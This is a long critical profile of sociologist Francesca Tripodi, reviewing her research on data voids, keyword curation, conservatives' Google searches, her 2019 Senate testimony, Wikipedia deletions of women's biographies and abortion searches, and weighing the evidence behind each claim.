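# Francesca Tripodi: Her Career and Her Research on Search Engines, Wikipedia and AI

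## Who is Francesca Tripodi, and how did she come to study search engines?

Francesca Tripodi is an American sociologist who studies how people look for information online and how organized groups take advantage of the systems that supply it, mainly Google and Wikipedia. She is a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), where her school became part of a new School of Data and Information Sciences in July 2026. Her main works are a 2018 report on how conservative voters check the news, 2019 Senate testimony about that research, a study of the biographies that Wikipedia's editors nominate for deletion, and a book, *The Propagandists' Playbook*.

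Tripodi began studying search engines fairly late, after research on domestic workers in Costa Rica, alligator hunters in Louisiana and an anonymous message board for college students.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-2000s | University of Southern California, Annenberg School of Communication | BA |
| Mid-2000s (thesis research) | Georgetown University | MA in communication, culture and technology |
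| About 2010 to 2017 | University of Virginia | MA and PhD in sociology |
| 2017 to 2018 | Data & Society Research Institute | Postdoctoral scholar, later affiliate |
| 2018 to 2020 | James Madison University | Assistant professor of sociology |
| From July 1, 2020 | UNC-Chapel Hill | Assistant professor, School of Information and Library Science (SILS); senior faculty researcher, Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP) |

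Tripodi's posts at Data & Society and James Madison overlapped. In mid-2018 she told an interviewer, in FEED's *Dr Francesca Tripodi*, that she had spent the past year at Data & Society, a New York non-profit that studies the social effects of data technology. She taught at James Madison for two years before moving to Chapel Hill, according to UNC Alumni's *An Astronaut for the Information Age*, so she must have started at James Madison in 2018. Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes*, a notice of her 2018 report, gives both titles. The heading of the University of Virginia's profile, *Francesca Tripodi*, mistakenly lists her as a professor of psychology, but the text correctly gives her field as sociology.

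### From Costa Rica to Yik Yak

As an undergraduate, Tripodi wanted to work in media rather than become an academic. Her first job was in Washington, at an institute that offers low-cost telecommunications training to people from developing countries. In *A bit about me*, a blog post from September 2013, she recounts dealing there with federal agencies and companies such as Cisco and Qualcomm. She then took a job at Georgetown, where she came to direct a program that brought rural high-school students to campus. She also used the staff tuition benefit to get a master's degree, and an adviser there helped her see that her questions were sociological.

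Tripodi's Georgetown thesis followed a group of domestic workers who were learning to use the internet at a Cisco Networking Academy in Costa Rica. Cisco judged the program by job growth, but Tripodi found benefits that this measure missed. In *Rethinking AI Responsibility* (2025), an interview for UNC's research magazine, Endeavors, she said the workers looked up their labor rights and felt more powerful in the jobs they already had. They had no cell phones, but they could afford to call their families on Skype from an internet café. She gave this account about twenty years later and without figures, so it is better evidence of what she took from the project than of how well the course worked.

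She began her doctorate at the University of Virginia in about 2010, and the media scholars Andrea Press and Siva Vaidhyanathan mentored her there. Her first fieldwork was on alligator hunting in rural Louisiana. She compared the Cajun life she saw with the version on the reality show "Swamp People", and asked how far media shape a community's sense of who belongs to it, and whether that depends on who controls the story. In 2013–14 she was a Praxis Fellow at the Scholars' Lab, the university library's center for digital research. The fellows built Ivanhoe, a game in which players take on roles to reinterpret a text, and the Scholars' Lab posts under her name cover wireframes, styling code and documentation. A programmer from the lab later wrote the script that collected her Wikipedia data.

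Her next subject came from her students. As a teaching assistant, she heard them talk about Yik Yak, a phone app that showed short anonymous messages to people nearby. Users could vote on each other's posts, and the app removed posts with enough downvotes, which its designers intended as a guard against bullying. Tripodi found students using downvotes to remove opinions instead. UNC Alumni give the example of posts supporting the Black Lives Matter movement, which disappeared while personal insults stayed up.

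While Tripodi was a doctoral candidate, UVA Today reported that she had read Yik Yak three times a day for a year and interviewed dozens of its users to study the app. Students who already felt at home at the university found it reassuring because the jokes were about their own campus. In *Yakking About College Life*, a book chapter on the same fieldwork, she argued that the voting that created this sense of belonging also created norms that constrained what people posted afterwards. The chapter emphasizes the app's design more than its anonymity. Her fieldwork could show how the voting affected users, but not how many posts it removed across all the campuses where students used Yik Yak.

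In her dissertation, *The Silenced Minority* (2017), Tripodi uses three case studies to argue that "the possibility of expression does not guarantee visibility". She is disputing the optimistic view that everyone gets a hearing on participatory media because anyone can post. Two of the cases are Yik Yak and Wikipedia. The third is probably the Louisiana work, since the abstract lists reality television among the platforms.

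The dissertation also groups the ways algorithms and other people obscure expression into four categories: avoidance, harassment, reappropriation and deletion. Avoidance, in the ordinary sense of the word, leaves researchers nothing to count, because students don't post what they have learned from the votes that the campus does not want to hear.

Harassment is easier to see. The public broadcaster BTPM (2016) reported calls on Yik Yak to lynch the Black student body president at Western Washington University, and threats to shoot Black students at the University of Missouri. These cases come from news coverage, not Tripodi's fieldwork, but they show the kind of pressure that can drive people off a platform formally open to them.

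Reappropriation, the least self-explanatory of the four, seems to mean that one group takes over another's language and puts it to a different use. danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society (she writes her name in lower case), gives a good example from outside the dissertation in her published talk *The Fragmentation of Truth* (2019). She describes a teenager who hears the term "social justice", types it into YouTube and finds a video from PragerU, a conservative producer, that presents the term as propaganda. Supporters of social justice can still use the phrase, but a newcomer who looks it up finds their opponents' account of it first.

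Deletion is outright removal, as with the Black Lives Matter posts on Yik Yak. It also occurs on Wikipedia. At edit-a-thons, where volunteers gather to write and improve articles, Tripodi heard editors complain that others kept nominating women's biographies for deletion even though the women clearly qualified for articles.

Tripodi's interest in what she calls "socio-technical vulnerabilities" connects these projects with her work on search. In *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, she told Walt Hickey that the phrase refers to groups using platforms in ways that the programmers neither anticipated nor intended. Students using an anti-bullying button against a political movement is a small example, and a search engine offers a much larger one. She turned to search at Data & Society, where she joined the Media Manipulation Initiative, a team that studied topics ranging from disinformation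 campaigns to how people find information they can trust. With boyd's advice and funding, she designed a project on how partisanship affects people's access to information. By the time UNC recruited her, her research was "search-engine intensive", as the dean who recruited her put it.

### How a search engine chooses its results

For each query, a search engine estimates which of the pages it knows about will most likely satisfy the person who typed it, because it has no list of correct answers. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), a primer from May 2018, describes the signals used in this estimate, including the text and title of a page, the words in links, the searches and clicks of earlier users, and the location of the searcher's computer. Michael Golebiewski worked on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

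Their example is the query "subway", which could mean a train or a sandwich shop. The search engine separates the two meanings statistically, without an engineer labeling them by hand, because pages with train timetables rarely discuss sandwich toppings and the two sets of pages have different patterns of links.

Relevance is how closely a page matches the words of a query, and it is a main basis on which search engines order their results. Tripodi told the Senate in April 2019 that Google takes in keywords and returns whatever it rates as the best match. She explained that Google also reads metadata, the tags publishers add to their content so that people can find it. A page can therefore be highly relevant and wrong. Search engines also consider other factors and give extra weight to news coverage, but a publisher who knows which words people will type can still improve a page's chances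 by using them. Marketers call this search engine optimization and have practiced it since Google's early days. A high position matters because, according to Golebiewski and boyd, fewer than 3% of queries on Bing lead anyone to the second page of results.

Autocomplete, or auto-suggest, offers ways to finish a query while the user is still typing. The suggestions come from other people's searches, so the more often people use a phrase, the more likely it is to appear. When Golebiewski and boyd typed "subway" into Bing, the suggestions included menu, specials, coupons and nutrition, and they concluded that more people were looking for the sandwich chain than the trains. Search companies block suggestions on some terms but do not write them, so when few people make a query, those few can shape the suggestions for everyone. For example, people who begin a search with "Jews are" tend to be looking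 for something hostile, and Bing suggested their wording to other users until it restricted those suggestions. Autocomplete can therefore show people phrases they had not thought of searching for.

### Data voids

Ranking by relevance works well when a search engine has many pages and past searches to draw on, as it does for "basketball". A search for a random string of letters simply returns nothing. Problems arise with search terms between these extremes, for which little good material exists. Golebiewski named these data voids. Search engines still return whatever is available, so whoever publishes on such a term first can dominate the results.

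The primer's harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. In early 2018, almost nobody was searching for it, and a search brought up mostly pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who put up a few pages containing the name and did a little optimization could probably have reached the front page of results. A manipulator would then have to get people to search for the name, for instance by mentioning it on talk radio or slipping it into a Wikipedia article.

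Such a lead can last for years. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest in which search consultants competed to rank first for "nigritude ultramarine", a nonsense phrase that had not appeared on the web before. The blogger Anil Dash beat them by writing one post and asking his readers to link to it. Fifteen years later, his post was still Google's top result.

Golebiewski and boyd illustrate the danger with Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town where a gunman attacked a Baptist church on November 5, 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before, and people who turned to Google after the news alerts found little except property listings and census data. In that situation, boyd explained in her talk, Google takes fresher material from Twitter and Reddit. Far-right groups knew this and filled both sites with posts linking the town, and then the gunman's name,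 to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascist activists. They also used fake Twitter accounts to suggest the link to reporters. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the autocomplete suggestions.

A journalist at Newsweek noticed the campaign and wrote an article about it that boyd considered very decent. But the headline attributed the claim that Antifa was responsible to "far-right media" only at the end, and Google shortens long headlines to fit its page. Searchers therefore saw "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", which by boyd's account stayed at the top of Google's results about the shooting for 72 hours. VICE and the fact-checking site Snopes published corrections. The episode is good evidence that a small group can capture a search term for a short time, and that reporters can help them by accident. Neither the primer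 nor the talk includes a measure of how many readers believed the story.

A void like the Sutherland Springs one fills within days as proper reporting arrives. Others last for years, and removing bad pages doesn't fix them because new ones can take their place unless somebody writes something better. Google has tried showing a banner that warns users the results may be unreliable. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson and Williams (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and looked for this banner. It was rare, and it appeared and disappeared over short periods even when the results barely changed. In August 2024 it stopped appearing altogether. Using their own models, Robertson and Williams found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked with the banner. The multiple depends on how a model defines low quality,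 and searches that people post on social media are not typical. Even so, Google seems to have flagged only a small part of the total, and Robertson and Williams found about as many voids with their models after the banners had gone.

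## What did she find about conservatives, Google and political keywords?

At Data & Society, Tripodi studied how conservative voters decide which news to believe. From May 2017 to January 2018, a period that included Virginia's election for governor, she spent hundreds of hours with two Republican groups in the state, a women's club and a college chapter. She went to their meetings, rallies, phone banks, barbecues, Bible studies and church services. She also held interviews and focus groups with thirty members and acquaintances of the groups, fourteen men and sixteen women aged 18 to 70, and followed what they shared on Facebook.

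Her report on this work, *Searching for Alternative Facts* (May 2018), disputes the idea that fake news tricked people into voting for Donald Trump. Most of the people she interviewed followed a wide range of news. One of them, a congressional staffer she calls Andrew, read or listened to The Wall Street Journal, NPR, CNN, The Guardian and Al Jazeera, among others. He concluded that "They all lie in one way or the other," and he tried to read the transcript of a speech before reading anyone's account of it.

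### Scriptural inference

Tripodi calls this habit scriptural inference. People read the news as they read the Bible, by going to primary texts and comparing them with media accounts. She saw it at a Bible study, where about thirty people spent an hour on some twenty lines of scripture. The pastor also had them read a few lines of the new tax bill this way and discuss who might gain or lose. He told everyone to go home, read the bill and do their own research instead of trusting press coverage.

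The people Tripodi met already distrusted the press, and close reading tended to deepen their distrust. A news story can include only part of a speech, so a reader who knows the whole speech will usually find something missing. Hannah, a lawyer in her thirties, had listened to Trump's remarks about the 2017 white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville. She believed the media had attributed the words "fine white supremacists" to him. He had never said those words, and she took this as proof that the media twisted what he said. Close reading also works badly for stories that have no primary text. Several students dismissed the investigation into Russian interference because they had seen no evidence they could check themselves.

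Everyone whom Tripodi asked about "doing your own research" began with a Google search, often typing in a phrase exactly as they had heard or read it. Many thought the top results were the most accurate or represented a consensus, and few understood how Google chooses them. Because Google relies so heavily on relevance, a phrase from a conservative speech tends to bring up pages by other people who use that phrase. As a result, people who sincerely try to check a claim come away surer of it. Sarah, who runs her own business, said she sometimes found only what she had already read on Twitter. Tripodi thinks Sarah took this to mean that no other perspective existed.

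Tripodi studied thirty people from two groups, which is enough to show how this process works but not how common it is. She did not study liberals, so she could not say whether they read the news differently, though she suspected that they use Google in much the same way. She admitted in a footnote that her interviewees may not have gone back to the original speeches and documents as they said they did. The Bible study is firmer evidence because she observed it in person.

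### Different words, different results

To see what such searches return, Tripodi ran some herself on January 25, 2018. Trump had tweeted that players who knelt during the national anthem were hurting the National Football League's ratings. When she searched for "NFL ratings down", all the top headlines said viewership had fallen. A search for "NFL ratings up" returned headlines saying fans were still supporting the league.

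Tripodi ran another pair of searches about an ad from the governor's race. In it, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, accused the Democrat, Ralph Northam, of approving $1.4 million in taxpayers' money for a fake Chinese company. At a phone bank, Tripodi asked the organizer what she could send to voters who doubted this, and he said they could "Google it!" A search for "Northam fake Chinese company" returned a local news story and a page from FactCheck.org on what the ad left out. When she added "1.4 million", she got only conservative content. She told the Senate the following year that the top results included opinion pieces by the Republican Governors Association and a conservative politician, a link to the group that had paid for the ad, and a forum promoting a racist conspiracy theory about immigration. This is the better of the two examples because a sum of money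 has no political slant of its own. Adding the figure presumably led to conservative pages because conservatives kept repeating it.

Tripodi has since offered a more general explanation. It starts from what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild calls a deep story, a familiar story that feels true to those who grew up with it, whether or not it is. People tell such stories in what Tripodi calls an ideological dialect, the wording that their background and worldview lead them to use, and they use the same wording when they search. In a 2024 conference talk, published as Tripodi and Moeller's *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (2025), she compared two searches about immigrants and voting. "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" returned pages from the state's secretary of state and from King County's government. The most prominent result for "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" was an almost twenty-year-old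 newspaper article about illegal aliens voting.

She told her audience that these two searches were illustrations without scientific backing. She did not mention another weakness, which is that one search asks what the law allows and the other asks about a crime, so a good search engine should return different pages. A proper test would give people the same question and let them choose their own words, as Tripodi has done with searches about abortion. She acknowledged a different weakness in her 2018 searches, which did not account for her own search history.

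### Two Senate hearings

In 2019 the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the Constitution, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz, held two hearings on whether technology companies suppress conservatives. Tripodi testified at both. She argued that people accusing the companies of bias looked only at what Google returns and ignored what users type and what publishers supply.

The first hearing, on April 10, was *Stifling Free Speech* (2019). The witnesses included policy directors from Facebook and Twitter, the director of the anti-abortion film "Unplanned", and an official of the Susan B. Anthony List, which campaigns against abortion. Facebook and Twitter denied bias, although The Washington Times (2019) reported that Twitter's representative apologized to Senator Marsha Blackburn because the company had pulled her campaign's anti-abortion ad. The subcommittee's top Democrat, Mazie Hirono,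 dismissed the Republicans' case as anecdotes and a misunderstanding of the companies' algorithms, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook, Google accused of anti-conservative bias at U.S. Senate hearing* (2019).

Tripodi testified that searching for "PragerU censorship", a reference to the conservative video producer, brought up mainly conservative pages affirming that the censorship was real. This is evidence against the claim that Google hides conservative views. PragerU was also good at getting its videos found. To reach people looking for liberal material, it tagged as many videos "democrat" as "republican", and more with "feminism" or "womens march" than with "conservative". Conservative outlets also did well with subjects that nobody else covered. When Tripodi searched for Nellie Ohr, the wife of a former Justice Department official, the first seven results were all conservative.

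The July 16 hearing, *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019), focused on Google. In *Statement by Dennis Prager to Senate Committee* (2019), PragerU's co-founder complained that Google had restricted 56 of PragerU's 320 five-minute videos, including one on the Ten Commandments, because they were conservative. In *Testimony of Karan Bhatia* (2019), Google's vice president for government affairs answered that the restriction affects only the few viewers who choose to filter out mature content. Reason (2019), a libertarian magazine, pointed to Google records showing that the same filter blocked 71% of the videos from The Young Turks, a left-wing channel. By Prager's figures, it blocked about 18% of PragerU's five-minute videos.

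The psychologist Robert Epstein made a more serious charge. As Tripodi summarized his work, he argued that Google's results lean liberal and could sway elections, and he drew on an experiment with independent voters in which he chose the queries himself. She called choosing the queries a methodological error, because people with different politics type different things. Her criticism goes too far, because an experimenter has to keep the query the same to measure the effect of the ranking. Tripodi's own comparisons change the query, so they cannot show whether Google favors one side when the words are identical.

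A test by The Economist, which Bhatia cited, provides better evidence on that point. The magazine modeled what unbiased results would look like, based on each news site's output, reach and accuracy. It then searched for 31 terms on every day of 2018, collected 175,000 links and found no sign of political bias. But the test assumes that the ranking criteria Google describes are neutral.

Tripodi also told the July hearing that Fox News was 6.7 times as likely as MSNBC to tag its YouTube videos "AOC", the initials of the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. When Tripodi Googled "AOC" that month, the top stories came from Fox News and the New York Post, and she said this was no accident. But the tags were on YouTube and the stories were on Google, so the tags do not explain the search results. Fox may also just have covered Ocasio-Cortez more.

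Tripodi and Google agreed that the company does not discriminate against conservatives, but they disagreed about YouTube. Tripodi said that YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos to keep them watching. One of her main pieces of evidence was the experience of another scholar, Zeynep Tufekci, who watched Trump rallies on YouTube and found that it then played white-supremacist rants. One person's viewing is weak evidence for a claim about the whole system. Bhatia said that the company was reducing the spread of harmful misinformation and "borderline" material.

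Tripodi ended by saying that "if content is readily available, it is not being suppressed." This fits awkwardly with her dissertation, which had argued two years earlier that being able to speak on a platform does not guarantee being seen there. PragerU was clearly visible, with more than two million YouTube subscribers, but a less prominent conservative could have used the dissertation's argument against her.

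### The Propagandists' Playbook

Tripodi's book *The Propagandists' Playbook* (Yale University Press, 2022) shifts the focus from people who search to people who try to influence what they find. Its central idea is keyword curation, in which propagandists choose a phrase that is still a data void, tag pages and videos with it, and promote it so that people who search for it find that content. To promote the phrase, they rely on what Tripodi and Moeller describe as an extensive network outside the internet, including radio and television personalities, that repeats it until people are curious enough to search. Politicians help by telling their audiences to look things up.

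Her main example in the talk is "stop the steal", the slogan of those who falsely claimed that Trump had won the 2020 election. Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, shows a small rise in searches just before the 2016 election and another around the 2018 elections. Archived tweets from 2016 already link the phrase to Trump's movement, to doubts about absentee and postal ballots, and to the financier George Soros, a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. By Tripodi's account, searches peaked just before the 2020 election, dipped after it, and climbed again before January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. In the days before the attack, Google completed "stop the" with "steal rally" and directed people to the nearest one.

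The slogan conveys little by itself. Tripodi thinks it caught on because of the deep story behind it, in which outsiders are stealing elections from real Americans. She traces this story to the years after the Civil War, when Black men could vote for the first time and elected a record number of Black representatives. W. E. B. Du Bois recorded the accusations of fraud that followed.

The search data show that the phrase was already in use four years before it became famous. They can't show who was promoting it or whether anyone who used it in 2016 was preparing for 2020. The autocomplete suggestion of a rally could have come from a planned campaign, heavy news coverage or both.

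Many propagandists urge people to look up a claim instead of simply telling them what to believe. In *‘Do your own research’* (2023), Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick explain this with the concept of affordances, meaning what people perceive a technology can do for them. They argue that pundits and conspiracy theorists "activate" an affordance by priming their audience to use a tool in a way that will validate their claims. With a search engine, this means encouraging people to check a claim using words that lead back to it, so that the audience takes part in the disinformation.

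Tripodi calls the result the IKEA effect of misinformation. Business researchers have found that people value furniture more when they assemble it themselves, even if it is no better than a ready-made piece. She thinks people likewise value a conclusion more when they piece it together from their own searches. The analogy is plausible, but the furniture research did not measure belief in the news.

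### Does searching make false news more convincing?

Tripodi's fieldwork could not measure how much a search changes what people believe. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five experiments with Americans. The researchers showed participants recent, popular news articles and asked whether each was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer. Some experiments compared people who were required or encouraged to search with people who were not. In others, the same people rated an article before and after searching.

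| Experiment | Articles | Comparison | Change in share rating false stories true | Change in share rating true stories true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | Same people, before and after | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3 | Same articles, 3 to 6 months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
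| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | Same people, before and after | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | Searchers and non-searchers | +10.7 points | +15 points |

In the first four experiments, searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe a false story. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it stopped believing it. But searching often raised belief in true stories too, and in experiments 1 and 5 it raised belief in true stories more than in false ones. So the results are a poor argument for telling people not to search at all.

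In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of those, 77% returned at least one unreliable news source, compared with 21% of the rest. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries containing that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those containing "famine" without "engineered". This strongly supports Tripodi's account of keyword curation, because adding one unusual word changed the results.

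The evidence for ideological dialects is weaker. People whose politics matched a false story's slant were slightly more likely to see unreliable results, but the difference was not statistically significant. Low digital literacy better predicted who would paste in the headline, which doesn't require any particular worldview.

Aslett and colleagues' results also lend little support to the IKEA effect. Searching raised belief in false stories among people whose results included a fair amount of unreliable news, but made no difference among those who saw only very reliable sources. If the effort of searching were persuasive in itself, belief should have risen in both groups, unless the reliable sources canceled out the effect. The researchers caution that they did not control which results people saw, so this comparison can't establish cause.

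Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* quotes Tripodi saying that the experiments supplied evidence for what many researchers had been theorizing. It also quotes two outside experts on the experiments' limits. Danaë Metaxa noted that not all participants could choose whether to search, as they would at home. Joel Breakstone pointed out that the fact-checkers disagreed about some stories and that searching misled people more on those, so some of the effect may come from confusing articles. A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online. Searching may well help when there is plenty of good material.

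A Google spokesperson told Scientific American that the company emphasizes quality in its rankings and tries not to expose people to misleading information "that they are not looking for". That leaves out the people Tripodi worries about, who search for a propagandist's phrase. The spokesperson acknowledged that data voids are a continuing problem for every search engine and mentioned the warnings Google puts on some fast-changing topics. Robertson and Williams found such warnings on no more than ten of their 1.4 million queries in any of three rounds of searching, though they would have missed many because the warnings are short-lived.

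Their queries came from social media posts that told people to search for something, which makes them a good sample of the practice Tripodi describes. In October 2023, Google warned of unreliable results for only 0.021% of them. It never showed the warning when a query limited results to one site, so a promoter could avoid it by telling people to search within a site such as Infowars. Robertson and Williams's models classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids. These figures weight every query equally, however, and a popular one such as "stop the steal" can reach far more people than thousands of obscure ones.

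## What has she found about Wikipedia, abortion searches and libraries?

Search engines rely heavily on Wikipedia. In a talk she published with Moeller, Tripodi pointed out that many of the fact boxes beside Google's results draw on it. Decisions by Wikipedia's volunteer editors therefore affect people who never open Wikipedia. Tripodi's research on those decisions grew out of her dissertation.

### How Wikipedia decides who gets an article

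Anyone can start a Wikipedia article, but its subject must be what editors call notable. A person is notable if reliable, independent sources have covered them in some depth. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2025) describes several ways to remove an article. Speedy deletion is for clear cases, such as vandalism or a duplicate page. If nobody is likely to object, an editor can propose deletion without a debate. Doubtful cases go to a forum called Articles for Deletion, where editors debate whether to keep the article, delete it, merge it into another or replace it with a redirect. After about a week, an administrator reads the discussion and carries out the decision. If the editors can't agree, the article stays.

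Tripodi opens *Ms. Categorized* (2021) with the case of Donna Strickland, a laser physicist. Someone created a Wikipedia page about her on March 7, 2014. Another editor flagged it for speedy deletion within six minutes, and it was soon deleted. When Strickland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018, becoming the first woman to win it in 55 years, people who looked her up on Wikipedia found no article.

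Tripodi attributes the deletion of Donna Strickland's 2014 Wikipedia page to doubts about Strickland's notability. But The Signpost, the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, reported in *What Donna Strickland can teach us about the media and ourselves* (2018) that the page was deleted as a copyright violation.

A better example came four years later, in March 2018, when a new user wrote a fresh draft. A volunteer reviewer declined it on May 23, about four months before the prize. The reviewer, who edits as Bradv, wrote in *Strickland incident* (2018) that nobody else had worked on the draft and that its author never edited Wikipedia again. Huq and Ciampaglia say the draft failed because editors did not consider Strickland notable enough. But notability depends on sources, so a reviewer can decline a thinly sourced draft about an important scientist without judging her work. Neither the page nor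 the draft went through Articles for Deletion, the process Tripodi measured.

### Women's biographies at Articles for Deletion

In 2016 and 2017 Tripodi attended 15 edit-a-thons and interviewed 23 established Wikipedians and 10 new editors. At an event on women in science, a whiteboard listed 22 researchers who had no article, and librarians had brought out books and archive material about them. Most of the newcomers she interviewed had hoped to add hundreds of women and were dismayed that part of one article took all day. None of them put their article on a watchlist to follow later changes. Experienced editors did this for them, because others often nominated the new pages for deletion, sometimes before the event was over.

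One interviewee told Tripodi about Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded the Black Fashion Museum and died in 2007. Lane's Wikipedia article was created eight years later, at an edit-a-thon. Another editor moved it out of the main encyclopedia, describing Lane as "a person not yet shown to meet notability guidelines", although the article already cited seven independent sources, including The Washington Post and the Smithsonian.

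To find out whether such cases were typical, Tripodi collected the 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Over that period, biographies of women rose from 16.83% to 18.25% of all biographies on English Wikipedia, but they made up more than 25% of those nominated every month, and 41% in April 2017.

Women's biographies were also more likely to survive the deletion debates. Editors kept about 25% of them, compared with 17% of the men's. Tripodi counts each kept biography as a mistaken nomination, because the editors decided that the person was notable after all. The paper calls the difference statistically significant, although it prints the words "chi-square statistic value" where the number should be. With this many biographies, an eight-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

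The comparison of nominations is weaker than it looks. Huq and Ciampaglia cite an estimate that women make up roughly 25% of Wikipedia's biographies of living people. If editors mostly nominate living people, whose reputations are less settled, women's share of nominations is close to what one would expect. Women's biographies also tend to be newer, because groups such as Women in Red write missing articles about women. New articles are shorter and attract more scrutiny, and Tripodi's data don't include an article's age when it was nominated.

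The comparison of kept articles partly avoids these problems, because it covers only articles that somebody had already nominated for deletion. But women's biographies may have more defenders. Women in Red has a bot that alerts members when someone nominates one of their articles, so they can add sources before the debate closes. Some of the eight-point gap could therefore come from this rescue work. Tripodi disagrees with those who see the kept articles as a sign that the system works. She argues that the rescue work is an unfair burden, because editors who write about women have to spend time defending pages that should never have been in doubt.

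As one supporting example, Tripodi attributes a fall in women's share of biographies to deletions, but the fall was too large for deletions to explain. The share dropped from 17.90% to 17.53% in a single week of February 2018 and took seventeen months to recover. With about 1.5 million biographies on the site, a fall of that size would mean losing more than 6,000 women's biographies in a week. By her own percentages, editors nominated only about 5,500 for deletion in the whole 38 months. A change in how the underlying database counted people is a likelier cause.

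She also suggests that Strickland's prize briefly made editors more careful, because the gap between women and men closed in October and November 2018. But the gap closed again in May 2019, and it was slightly reversed in June 2018, before the prize. Ordinary monthly variation could explain all of these changes.

Huq and Ciampaglia provide the best check on her findings. Using records from 2001 to November 2023, they measured how long nearly two million biographies lasted before someone nominated them at Articles for Deletion. Women's biographies were still nominated sooner than men's, even though editors took longer to agree on deleting them. Editors also merged women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. However, Tripodi cites Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019), who studied about 6,300 deletion debates and found that women academics were no more likely than male academics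 to lose their articles. The evidence for unequal treatment is stronger for nominations than for final verdicts.

None of this explains why editors nominate women sooner. Tripodi thinks much of it is implicit bias, but she told her 2024 audience that she couldn't test editors' motives with her data. One clue in the paper is that several nominations of women in one month used the same pasted sentence, "I don't see how she manages to pass our notability guidelines." One or two people could have made all of those nominations. If a few editors account for much of the gap, Wikipedia could narrow it by dealing with them, which would be much easier than changing the attitudes of thousands of volunteers.

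Tripodi returned to the subject in *“Too Soon” to Count?* (2023), with Mackenzie Lemieux and Rebecca Zhang. Editors use "too soon" for people who may deserve an article one day but don't yet have enough independent coverage. The study measured academics' coverage by their presence in search engines. According to Huq and Ciampaglia, women with high coverage were more likely to lose their articles as "too soon", regardless of race, and this was not true of men. The measure is rough, because a large number of search results may include few reliable sources. CITAP makes a broader claim in its summary of the study, that editors are less likely to consider someone notable "if you're not a white man." The "too soon" result supports this claim better for gender than for race.

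### Searching for an abortion

Tripodi made up the queries for her early comparisons of search terms herself. For *Abortion Near Me?* (2023), she and Aashka Dave let participants choose the words. She said in her talk that they met with 52 people at five libraries in different parts of North Carolina. The article's abstract gives 42 people from four counties, so the published analysis may leave some of them out. Participants used a university laptop with no user profile, so that their search histories would not affect the results.

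The researchers asked each person to imagine that a good friend was unexpectedly pregnant and considering an abortion. Participants stated their position and then looked for information that fitted it. A little over half said they would support the friend's decision to end the pregnancy. Almost all of these typed "Planned Parenthood" (a national network of clinics), "abortion near me", or "abortion" and the name of the state. Those who would not support the decision used much more varied queries. Some looked for adoption and others for a counseling service for the friend, and in general they did not search for Planned Parenthood.

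This is a better test of ideological dialects than her earlier examples, but like them it doesn't separate people's wording from their purpose. Someone looking for a clinic would type different words from someone looking for an adoption agency, even if both talked about abortion the same way. A stricter test would have both groups look up the same fact, such as how late in a pregnancy state law allows an abortion.

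Searching for "Planned Parenthood near me" brought up the nearest branch. But many of the top results for "abortion near me," on both Google Search and Google Maps, were crisis pregnancy centers, even though nothing in that query suggests the searcher wants to be talked out of an abortion. These centers do not provide abortions and try to dissuade women from having one.

Tripodi and Dave blame advertising and search engine optimization. According to CITAP's *Hey Google*, they argue that the centers buy ads and build websites that look like those of health clinics. The centers came up for both "abortion near me" and "alternatives for abortion", two searches with opposite aims. The researchers infer that Google's advertising system connects the centers with the word "abortion" whatever the searcher intends. Google labels some places according to whether they provide abortions, but Tripodi and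 Dave think these labels could still lead people to confuse the centers with clinics that offer other reproductive health care, such as exams and contraception.

Other investigations have found similar results on a larger scale. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes a test in Phoenix using a Google account set up as a woman on a low or average income. In searches from that account for how to get an abortion, 56% of the ads came from crisis pregnancy centers. The group found that in two large cities, Google was more likely to show these ads to lower-income users.

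In *Googling for Abortion* (2022), Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson found that Google returned fewer abortion clinics for searches from poor and rural areas. This may partly reflect a shortage of clinics there. The results improved significantly after a major change to Google's algorithm, so findings from one period may not hold for the next.

### Teaching people to search in libraries

Tripodi thinks librarians are well placed to help people search because their communities trust them. *Libraries Combating Disinformation* (Tripodi, Stevenson and colleagues, 2023) reports on a visit to Montana in November 2021. The researchers watched patrons at two libraries for about six hours a day and interviewed six librarians from three libraries, as well as two university extension educators. They also gave fifteen patrons search tasks and asked them to think aloud.

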